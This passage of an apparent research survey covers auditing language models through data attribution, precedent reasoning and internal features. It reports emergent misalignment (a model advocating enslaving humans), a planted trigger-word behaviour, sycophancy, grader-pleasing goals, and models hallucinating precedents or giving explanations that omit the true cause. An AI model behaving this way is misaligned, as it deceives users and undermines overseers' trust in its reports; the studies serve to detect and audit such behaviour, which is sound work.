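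Since the two approaches can go wrong for different reasons, an auditor could check one against the other. Suppose a loan model refuses an applicant, and the most influential training cases are refusals of people with much lower incomes and many more defaults. Those cases would be poor precedents, because the grounds for refusal were much stronger in them. The mismatch might mean that the model responded to something the cases share that is not on the list, such as a postcode, or that the influence estimate is wrong. To find out, the auditor would need to change the postcode and run the model again.

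## Retraining tests of data attribution

We can check an attribution score by removing the training examples it ranks highest, retraining the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted. If it does, those examples helped cause the behaviour. But an auditor who wants to know what a system generalized also needs to know which feature of the examples mattered, and researchers have had much less success finding that.

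### Designing the test

The strictest test changes a single example and keeps everything else the same, down to the random numbers. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes such a test for pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Each comparison used two runs that were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, one run received a passage of 194 tokens (words or parts of words) in one of the 256 rows of its training batch. Training was deterministic after that, so the passage must have caused any later difference between the two models.

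Each such comparison takes a full training run, so testing many examples at once is more practical. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses two common tests with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The first uses 100 models, each trained on a different half of the data. The attribution method predicts each model's loss from the examples in its half, and the test measures how closely the predictions follow the actual losses. The second removes the 50 to 300 examples that the method ranks as most influential and compares the result with removing the same number at random. This control separates the effect of removing those particular examples from the effect of having less data.

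Neither test checks whether the influential examples are recognisably related to the behaviour. To check that, the experimenter has to know in advance what the model learned and which examples it learned it from.

### Do influential examples contain the relevant property?

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a retraining test for grammatical patterns and facts. They trained one model on a full body of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a certain pattern. They gave both models pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. If only the model trained on the full text assigned the correct sentence a higher probability, it had probably learned to do so from the removed sentences. They then tested whether attribution methods could find such sentences in a sample of about five million.

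The models had the same design as GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives results for training on the largest amount of text. The last column gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the pattern, for the best of three influence-function methods.

| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy with the pattern in training | Accuracy without it | Share of top ten with the pattern |
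|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

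These rankings used the difference between influence on the correct sentence and influence on the incorrect one. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well for "there" and for questions, but the contrast was essential for reflexives and words that need a negative. An auditor who does not know the correct alternative would therefore do worse on those last two patterns than the table suggests.

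All ten of the top results for reflexives from BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, contained the pattern. This is unsurprising, because words such as "himself" mark the pattern. Keyword search also matched the best attribution method on questions but did worse on the other two patterns. If an auditor already suspects a particular word, searching for it may be easier and more accurate than computing influence.

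Facts were harder to trace. The team used relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, limited to those whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text. They removed sentences that mentioned both names, and those that mentioned only one unless that name was very common. Accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points, from about 20%. The model trained on Wikipedia learned only 261 facts that its filtered counterpart did not, and the model trained on the other corpus learned only 52. For these facts, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the kind the team was looking for with the Wikipedia model, and at most 35% with the other.

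Most of the other sentences were related to the fact. With the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results from K-FAC, the most consistent of the three methods, mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. Other results stated the same relation for a different country.

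The grammar results also included many partial cues. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but a model could still learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The method may have returned superficially similar sentences that had no effect, or the model may really have learned from sentences outside the category the researchers had in mind. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the partial cues, so their experiment cannot show which explanation is right. They also trained each model only once, and influence scores can change with the random seed.

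### Learning from indirect evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did remove such sentences. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five models with 67 million parameters each, trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for correct sentences. They then used hand-written rules to exclude every sentence that contained the phenomenon itself, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text.

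Each retrained model started from the same parameters as its original and processed the remaining sentences in the same order. As a control, the team removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs they had not used in the ranking.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing those chosen for another. This is strong evidence that at least some of the partial cues in experiments like Sindlinger and colleagues' are real causes.

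It also shows that the training sentences that most influence a model's choice can be poor precedents for it. Somebody defending the model's choice of a reflexive pronoun would cite a sentence with the same construction. Such direct evidence made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, with a median of 5.7%. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 direct sentences did less damage than removing 60,000 indirect ones. That comparison somewhat understates the importance of direct evidence, since the team removed only a random sample of the direct sentences and left the rest in the training text.

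Grammatical structure explains what the indirect sentences had in common better than shared vocabulary does. Their word overlap with the test sentences, measured by BM25, was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences, and removing the 60,000 best keyword matches did less damage. Dai and colleagues also counted how many of the structural conditions in their hand-written rules each sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where they could make this comparison, the indirect sentences met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For example, one test pair involved a reflexive pronoun that had to agree with a subject containing a relative clause. An influential sentence in which ESPN personalities "portray themselves" had the reflexive and a subject, but no relative clause.

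This is as close as any of the retraining studies comes to finding the relevant feature. Still, Dai and colleagues say that their measure does not show which structures matter for a given phenomenon. They could look for structural similarity only because linguists had already described the phenomena in detail. They trained 270 models for the test, using about 5,700 GPU hours, and note that this would be infeasible for them with larger models.

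### When methods disagree

Schoenegger and Roth measured how far different kinds of attribution method agree. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets, including mathematics problems and programming tasks, and compared attribution scores for 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset. Each method used one of four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate text-comparison model, or shared words.

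One of their tests measures how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for keyword methods paired with methods based on text-comparison models. When they read some of the top-ranked documents, they found that keyword methods often responded to repeated phrases in the prompts. Several of the other methods grouped refusals of unsafe requests with questions about the model's knowledge cutoff. These examples share no topic, but both kinds teach the model to do something other than simply solve a task.

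Schoenegger and Roth deliberately measured agreement between methods rather than accuracy, so their results cannot show which method to trust. Retraining could decide between two methods that estimate the same thing, but methods often estimate different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) that an influence score depends on three choices: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and how the model then responds or retrains.

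They tested these choices on a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute the effects accurately. Measuring the behaviour by the model's raw score for a class, instead of by its loss, gave a significantly different ranking of the training examples. So did giving an example extra weight instead of removing it. The ranking by the effect of one further training step was almost unrelated to the ranking by the effect of fully re-optimising the model. Because the effects were computed accurately, better approximations would not remove these disagreements. A retraining test can therefore show that a method predicts the effect of removing data, but the method may still be a poor guide to another effect the auditor cares about.

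### Tracing emergent misalignment

Choosing the behaviour is especially difficult when a model develops a broad bad trait that no single answer captures. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case that gave the phenomenon its name, in which a model trained to write insecure code later advocated enslaving humans.

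A model trained on bad career advice can misgeneralize because the examples fit both a narrow rule, to give bad career advice, and a broad one, to be harmful. Each example is an equally good precedent for either rule. Data attribution might do better than arguments from precedent by identifying the examples that push the model towards the broad rule.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested this mainly on OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They fine-tuned it on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education, then asked it 44 questions on other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or whether to put a metal rod in an electrical socket. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned.

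To compute influence, they sampled several answers to each question and weighted each by how its grade compared with the average for that question. Good and bad answers then have weights of opposite sign, so the effects of features they share, such as being in English, should largely cancel out. The team then removed part of the career data and retrained, using 12 combinations of random starting points and data orders for each test.

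| Examples removed from the career data | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by a safety classifier | about 45% |
| 20% rated least harmful by a safety classifier | about 47% |

Attribution clearly found something that the safety classifier missed, but it is a weak remedy, because the model remained badly misaligned after the team removed the fifth of the data ranked most responsible. Even the least influential examples did some harm. In a separate test, models trained on only 5% of the data gave misaligned answers 60% of the time with one selection and 20% with another.

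When the team divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each, more influential groups generally produced more misalignment, so the effect was not confined to extreme scores. The ranking also didn't depend much on the choice of questions. Scores computed from half of the questions predicted misalignment on the full set about as well as scores computed from all of them.

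A further experiment used an equal mix of good and bad advice. The safety classifier told the two apart almost perfectly, better than the influence scores did. Yet removing examples by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing them by classifier, so how bad an example looks is evidently not the same as how much it changes the model.

Absurd advice was not clearly more influential than advice that was merely unhelpful. Among the ten most influential examples, one answer tells a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to spend six months watching home-renovation programmes, and another advises a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to become a lead scientist at NASA. Among the ten least influential, one answer recommends a beginners' course to an experienced engineer who asked for advanced courses, but another claims that visiting as many coffee shops as possible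 is a good way to find technology events in Amsterdam.

Paulo and colleagues tested such hunches by having a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence. But selecting training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did. They write that they have no convincing hypothesis about which characteristic is responsible.

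Two other findings make a simple answer less likely. First, the influence scores varied between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but between different models the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other subjects. If one property of the text explained everything, we would expect higher correlations between models. Scores from one model still helped to filter data for another, though usually less well than the target model's own. Second, a model trained only on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad advice in the training domain just under 80% of the time, down from about 95%. Some of the influential examples may therefore have taught the narrow lesson more effectively, with no special tendency to broaden it.

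### Attributing a named trait

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence, which measures how training examples influence an internal direction for a trait instead of the loss. They used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and datasets of misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and school mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed either the most or the least influential examples, retrained the models, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). Concept Influence separated the data better than ordinary influence functions in every domain and for both traits. Training on all the insecure code gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a small subset chosen for its influence gave a score roughly ten times as high.

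Much of the advantage may come from the internal direction and not from the influence calculation. A simple alternative, vector filtering, measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, without computing gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds. It worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with misaligned opinions, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which do not look evil. That failure matters for an audit because training data that resembles the behaviour it causes is the easiest kind to find by other means.

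Kowal and colleagues also tried to describe what the influential examples had in common by grouping them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into components that people can often label. One query was a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave the highest scores to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups based on Concept Influence scores also changed the trait more than removing them based on ordinary influence scores.

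These labels are much more informative than a list of documents. But they describe the topics of influential examples, and an example about conspiracy theories may have mattered because of its tone, its certainty or the way it answers the user. Removing the group removes all of these. Whoever runs the search also has to name the trait and find a direction for it first, which is difficult if nobody yet knows what the model has learned.

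The method's practical benefits were less clear on real data. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, a small share of which are toxic. Training on its English part raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from training on only the 5% of examples that vector filtering ranked as safest, which kept the instruction-following score at 67 and gave an evil score of 0.8.

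### When the training cases are the model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and learns from the rewards they receive. Tracing a behaviour to its source means finding the answers from which the model learned it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) presents BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for this problem, and applies it to a behaviour with a planted cause.

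The behaviour was to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first taught this to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with ten written examples. Nautiyal then trained the model for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the answers were eligible for a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. The answers that received the bonus are the true cause that an attribution method should find.

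Retraining supports this description. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, removing the rewarded answers lowered the frequency of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

The best attribution method did no better at finding rewarded answers than a control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behaviour. Nautiyal took as many top-ranked answers as there were rewarded ones and checked how many had received the bonus. The method and the control each found about 40%, when chance would give 9%. The table gives both results, followed by a harder test on individual answers. The score in that test is the probability that a method ranks an answer with the behaviour above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

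| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded answers found by the best attribution method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Rewarded answers found by gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Ranking individual answers by gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Ranking individual answers by gradient size | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Gradient size works in the first test because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers to it earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so it produced large gradients at the steps that contained rewarded answers. The methods had therefore detected when the model was learning without identifying what it learned from. Among the early steps that did change the model, every method was within about three percentage points of chance. None could have done much better, because the experiment recorded only one gradient for all the answers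 in a step.

For the second test, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each answer. The training logs did not contain the original texts, so the test used new answers from a saved version of the model. By that point in training, 82% to 93% of the model's answers contained QZXBT, so answers without it were unusual. The probability the model assigned to each answer separated the two kinds at least as well as the gradient methods did. The scores in the table correct for this, and no method consistently scored best. The results could also change with a new batch of answers from the same saved model. In the second run, a new batch lowered the score for gradient direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

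In all three runs, however, the gradient for the nonsense word alone, without the rest of the answer, pointed in a similar direction to a target built from real answers containing the word. It did not when Nautiyal built the target by putting the word at the start of an artificial reply. Attribution to short passages may therefore work better than attribution to whole answers, if the auditor knows where in the answer the behaviour occurs.

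These findings come from one small model, one learning algorithm and one planted word, and attribution may work better in other settings. But this setting was unusually easy in one important respect, because searching for QZXBT and checking the rewards would nearly identify the true cause. A goal such as pleasing the grader has no word to search for, and Højmark and colleagues could detect it only by changing what a model believed.

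### Removing a case removes all its features

These experiments find influential cases more easily than influential features because removing an example removes all its features at once. For example, we could take the CoinRun agent that learned to run right, remove the 20,000 most influential of its 100,000 training levels, and retrain. Whatever the new agent did, the remaining 80,000 levels would still fit both goals, reaching the coin and running right, and we would not know whether the coin or its position had made the removed levels important.

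Changing one feature and keeping the rest is more informative. The small ridge regression is again an example. It has one training case, a coin at the right-hand end, and equal penalties on both weights.

| Change to the training case | Score for a coin elsewhere | Score for the right-hand end without a coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Remove the case | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the coin but move it from the right-hand end | 1/2 | 0 |
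| Keep the position but delete the coin | 0 | 1/2 |

Removing the case lowers both scores equally. Moving the coin eliminates the tendency to go to the right-hand end, and deleting the coin strengthens it, so the coin's position was the feature that supported the unwanted behaviour. Langosco and colleagues made the same kind of change when they moved the coin in a few training levels as a remedy.

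Precedent arguments could help choose which feature of the training data to change before retraining. If a model's output can be defended only by assuming that a missing coin does not matter, the coin is an obvious feature to edit. Attribution could then select the training cases to edit. Editing one feature in a table means changing one column, but it is hard to make a paragraph less overconfident without changing anything else about it.

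Vetter and colleagues came close to such an experiment with emergent misalignment. They used sparse autoencoders to search four open models for internal components that became more active after fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice. They then strengthened these components in models trained on good advice. One component, which is active during requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, made 62% of a model's answers misaligned, which shows that it can cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning on bad advice had never produced more than 35%.

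To find out what sort of text might have taught the models these components, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the components. (The models' pre-training data are not public.) The top documents were about villains, domination, and machines or people bent on harm. To test whether such text causes misalignment, they fine-tuned models on these documents, but misalignment did not reliably follow. It did follow when they had a language model rewrite the same content as pairs of instructions and responses. The subject matter was evidently not enough. The difference could come from the question-and-answer form or from phrasing typical of a language model, and the experiment cannot separate these because the rewriting changed both.

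## Finding the factors in text and inside language models

Text isn't already divided into features the way a table is divided into columns, so it is hard to edit one feature at a time or to argue from precedent. Peters and colleagues build their case base from tables, where the features already have names, and use regression coefficients to determine which outcome each feature favors. A language model's training data include neither the feature names nor the outcomes they favor, so someone has to find the factors before citing a case.

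### Why similarity is not enough

Any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways, so a critic can object that similarity alone never justifies citing one as precedent for the other. A small calculation supports the objection. A place in CoinRun may or may not have the coin and may or may not be the right-hand end, which gives four kinds of place. If every possible grouping of these kinds counts as a property, there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, including odd ones such as "has a coin or is at the right-hand end, but not both". Any two different kinds agree on exactly 8 of the 16. By this count, the right-hand end with a coin is no more like the right-hand end without one than like an empty place in the middle. Mathematicians call the general result the ugly duckling theorem.

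Formal models of precedent avoid this by comparing cases only on listed factors, but their results then depend on where the list comes from. The factors could come from experts, from language models that read the cases, or from the internal workings of the model under audit.

### Lists from experts and from language models

Experts usually compile lists of factors by reading hundreds of decisions, as they did for CATO's trade-secret factors. Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, tested whether language models could do some of this work. They used 174 US court opinions on whether police had reasonable grounds to suspect a driver of drug trafficking. Language models read 50 of the opinions in batches of ten and proposed rough factors. Then either a person new to the field or a language model merged these into a final list. To test the lists, other language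 models marked which factors appeared in each opinion, and two classifiers predicted the court's conclusion from the marks. The scores are correlations, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing.

| Final list written by | Opinions marked by | Linear classifier | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Experts | Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Experts | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.41 |
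| Newcomer, from a model's draft | Llama 3 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Newcomer, from a model's draft | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Language model | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The experts' list did best overall, but the choice of model to mark the opinions mattered about as much as the choice of list. The test set had only about 35 opinions, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

An expert list can still miss something. Llama's list included the use of disguise, which Gray and colleagues traced to an opinion in which a state trooper explained that smugglers wrap drugs in Christmas paper. The team had not known about this passage and thought disguise might be a new factor, or at least a new kind of suspicious luggage. But Llama's list had no match for eight of the experts' factors.

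The newcomer and both language models also listed the officer's training and experience. Gray and colleagues count this as a mistake, because an officer's experience affects whether a judge believes the testimony but is not evidence against the driver. An auditor might still want it on the list. Courts mention it so often that a classifier trained on their opinions could learn to rely on it, and a list of only legally proper factors would not help anyone notice that reliance. Neither kind of reader is likely to list a document's length or layout, which a model could also use.

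In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) list factors in advance only for the new case and leave each past case as ordinary text. Each past case has its own agent, a language model that judges whether the new case's factors cover everything in the text. If they do, the agent reports which of those factors occur in it. They then use AA-CBR, the model in which past cases attack one another, to decide the new case.

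The team tried this on invented credit-card applications with ten possible factors, and counted how often the outcome matched what AA-CBR would decide from the true factors. With GPT-4o and rejection as the default outcome, the method was right 24% of the time when the new case had six factors and 98% when it had all ten. A single prompt containing every case and instructions for the argument scored 64% and 28%. The team concludes that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. But much of the rise is explained more simply by the agents answering too often that the factors covered a past case. That answer is usually wrong with six factors, which cover only 2⁻⁴, or 6.25%, of the possible past cases, but always right with all ten, which cover every past case.

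Even when a past case was relevant, the agents extracted its factors correctly only about 80% of the time. The team had kept only texts from which a language model had already recovered the right factors using the same instructions, so the errors mostly reflect instability in the extraction. For an audit, the most useful part of the design may be asking agents whether the list of factors covers a past case, because a "no" may mean that the list is missing something in that case.

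### Can language models compare precedents?

In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models trade-secret disputes, each described as a list of factors and paired with two precedents, and asked for a three-step argument like HYPO's. When the cases had factors in common, the models invented few false ones, less than 10% of the number supplied. They omitted far more factors than they invented. GPT-4o mentioned 85% of the supplied factors in the standard test, and GPT-4o mini mentioned 42%.

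In another 30 disputes, the new case shared no factor with either precedent, and the models had instructions to stop if they found this. GPT-4o stopped in 87% of these disputes, but three models never did. One model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no shared factors, then wrote that two factors were shared. A model that invents shared factors can defend any output, as can a proponent who may use AF-CBA's empty compensation, so an auditor learns nothing from its success.

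*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell which differences between cases matter. Kevin Ashley, who helped create HYPO, also worked on the test. It uses CATO's hierarchy to set three tasks of 253 problems each. The table gives the range for five models that reason before answering.

| Task | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
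| List the differences that weaken the comparison | 100% | 100% |
| Decide whether one difference can be emphasized, downplayed or both | 65% | 92% |
| List every difference that can be emphasized but not downplayed | 11% | 34% |

In the last task, one wrong or missing item made the whole answer wrong. In one problem, a model overlooked a factor that supported the same abstract concern by another route, so it treated a harmless difference as important. These are 2025 models, and current ones may do much better. An audit does not need a language model for this step, because the correct answers came from a short program that applies the rules exactly. A language model is useful for reading a case and finding its factors, which the program cannot do.

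### Concepts inside the model

An auditor could also look for factors in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A direction is a list of numbers, v, as long as a token's activations, a. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score, v·a. If the score is reliably high for passages about, say, reverse-engineering, it can serve as a dimension, and a score above some threshold can serve as a factor. Kowal and colleagues use scores like this to trace traits such as flattery to training examples.

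Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 CATO factors in three small open models. They used nearly 7,000 short passages written by a language model, each expressing a chosen factor, and about 900 that expressed none. For every factor in every model, a simple classifier applied to the activations scored at least 0.998 at ranking passages with the factor above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single feature from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into components, scored at least 0.86.

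However, a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words was also almost perfect. The activations therefore contain information about the factors, but the models may represent little more than the vocabulary that goes with them. In the smallest model, the best single feature for "the product could be reverse-engineered" was also the best one for "the defendant reverse-engineered it". The law treats a possibility and an act differently, and an auditor who used this feature as a factor would confuse the two. A better test would change the legal facts while keeping the wording similar, for example by having somebody other than the plaintiff take the security measures. Zhang and Ashley recommend tests of this kind.

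Being able to read a factor from the activations also does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Zhang and Ashley propose suppressing or amplifying the feature and checking whether the output changes, though they have not yet done so. Strengthening a component, as Vetter and colleagues did, shows only that it can cause a behaviour. To find out whether a feature normally causes a decision, an auditor should suppress it while the model makes that decision. Suppressing unrelated features equally strongly would be a sensible control, because any large disturbance might change the answer.

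Suppressing features inside the CoinRun agent could show whether it responds to the coin or to the coin's position, without building a new level. If the agent had one feature for the coin and another for the end wall, an auditor could suppress each in turn on an ordinary training level. But training never required the agent to distinguish the two, so it might have a single feature for both.

An auditor can find internal features before anyone has named them, which is one advantage they have over any written list. The autoencoders that Zhang and Ashley used have between 16,384 and 65,536 features at each layer. An auditor could pick out the ones that change a decision most and name them afterwards. To name a feature, people look at the texts that activate it and guess what they have in common, which brings back the problem that texts can be alike in countless ways. A proposed name is another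 generalization from examples, so it too needs testing on new texts that would distinguish it from rival names.

### Whether a cited case drove the decision

If we simply ask a language model which precedent it relied on, the answer may be a precedent that doesn't exist. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent mentioned in models' answers and judged 66.9% of the mentions of precedents to be hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the mentions of laws.

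A real citation may also have had no effect on the decision. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, required seven open models to name the legal authority behind each verdict, then changed the authority while keeping the facts the same. In one set of tasks, they asked about a different article of the European Convention on Human Rights or a different area of US law. In another, they replaced the name of a precedent in a court opinion with "Doe v. Roe". The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of answers. Their verdicts changed in 30% to 77% of cases in the first set of tasks, but in at most 22% of cases when only the precedent's name changed.

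These figures do not by themselves show that the citations were unfaithful. A state may have violated both articles or neither, so the same verdict can be correct for both. A verdict that does not depend on a precedent's name may still depend on the description of it in the surrounding text. Sadhu and colleagues therefore call the rates for changed articles and areas of law descriptive. They also found that verdicts were somewhat sensitive to the authority, since changing the article of the Convention altered 31% to 59% of them, while rewording the question altered 14% to 23%.

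Placing the precedents in the prompt allows a more direct test, because an experimenter can then change a precedent's facts and its outcome separately. Yao, Chen and colleagues did this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), using 65 requests, such as refund and warranty claims, that were close calls under a written policy. They instructed the models to apply the policy's criteria. Each request came with three past cases that were near-copies of it, with a few details changed so that the facts clearly called for approval or denial. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request. Without past cases, it approved 51.5% of the requests.

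| Recorded decision in the past cases | Past facts call for approval | Past facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing only the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate by an average of 39.1 percentage points. A warning that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly reduced the effect to 21.8 points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect, with stronger past cases making approval of the current one less likely. For example, a shower that goes cold after ten minutes looks like a minor inconvenience next to a rental with no running water, which is a strong case for a refund.

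In the table, the rate is highest next to approvals of weaker requests and lowest next to refusals of stronger ones, as expected from a fortiori reasoning. But the same ordering appeared when only the facts were shown, without the decisions. The pattern could therefore come from two separate tendencies, copying labels and contrasting facts, without any reasoning from precedent.

The shower request also shows how a stated reason can leave out the cause of a decision. DeepSeek refused the request all six times when the three past cases were weak complaints marked as denied, and approved it all six times when the same complaints were marked as approved. Yao and colleagues quote the reason given for one of these approvals, which cites the policy's rule on advertised amenities but not the past decisions. This single example cannot show how often such omissions occur.

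Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the labels, but the team did not detect this tendency in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. All six models approved fewer requests when the unlabelled past cases had facts favouring approval.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own decisions help people predict their behaviour. But in one case it reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned over $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason, then reversed its prediction when the researchers changed the person's race and marital status, which the explanation had not mentioned. So explanations can be useful overall and still omit the feature an auditor most needs to know about. An auditor should therefore treat a precedent that a model cites to explain its decision as a hypothesis. If the precedent is in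 the prompt, testing it takes only a few more runs with the case edited or removed. If the model learned it in training, a comparable test requires retraining.

### Guiding a model with decided cases

Some researchers want to use decided cases to shape a model's behaviour. Caputo argues that developers should combine rules and cases when they fine-tune models, much as courts do. The essay draws on Dworkin's view that judges work from principles and on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy. It connects these ideas with Constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles, and with case-based methods. Caputo's argument is theoretical, but the essay cites two proposals from machine-learning researchers, Case Repositories and Case Law Grounding. Yao and colleagues report that, in most of the communities the Case Law Grounding team studied, new decisions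 matched the correct answers better when they were based on past decisions than when they were based on general rules.

That is evidence that cases can steer decisions, but it does not show what a model has learned. A model that only copied the label of the nearest past case would also do well if the labels were right. Yao and colleagues compared DeepSeek's decisions on close calls with the consensus of three human annotators. Agreement rose by 20.5 points when the labels on the past cases matched the annotators' answer and fell by 18.6 points when they contradicted it, so a test using only correct labels would have made the model look well guided.

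Even correctly labeled past cases sometimes lowered agreement with the annotators. When a keyword search chose the cases, agreement was 19.7 points lower for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15.4 points lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than when the models saw no cases. The requests were deliberately difficult and the past cases unusually similar to them, so the harm may be smaller in ordinary use.

Fine-tuning on decided cases changes the model itself. But the new cases are training examples like the original ones, so they help determine which rule the model learns only if the rival rules lead to different outcomes in some of them.

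## Studies of people who are shown training cases

A cited case can expose a wrong rule only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it, and few researchers have checked whether readers do. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) mentions a review in which only about 1% of papers on explanation by past cases included adequate user tests. Researchers have tested other kinds of explanation more often, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the question of whether a more accurate explanation helps people understand the model better as "largely untested".

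### Detecting a wrong rule

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers were sound, while others relied on a signal that the researchers had planted in the training images of one class, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

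The team warned one group of participants about possible false signals but not the other. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first showed the training images that most influenced the prediction, as estimated by influence functions. The second, SmoothGrad, highlighted the pixels that mattered most. The third, TCAV, measured how strongly a class depended on a concept someone had chosen, such as stripes. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

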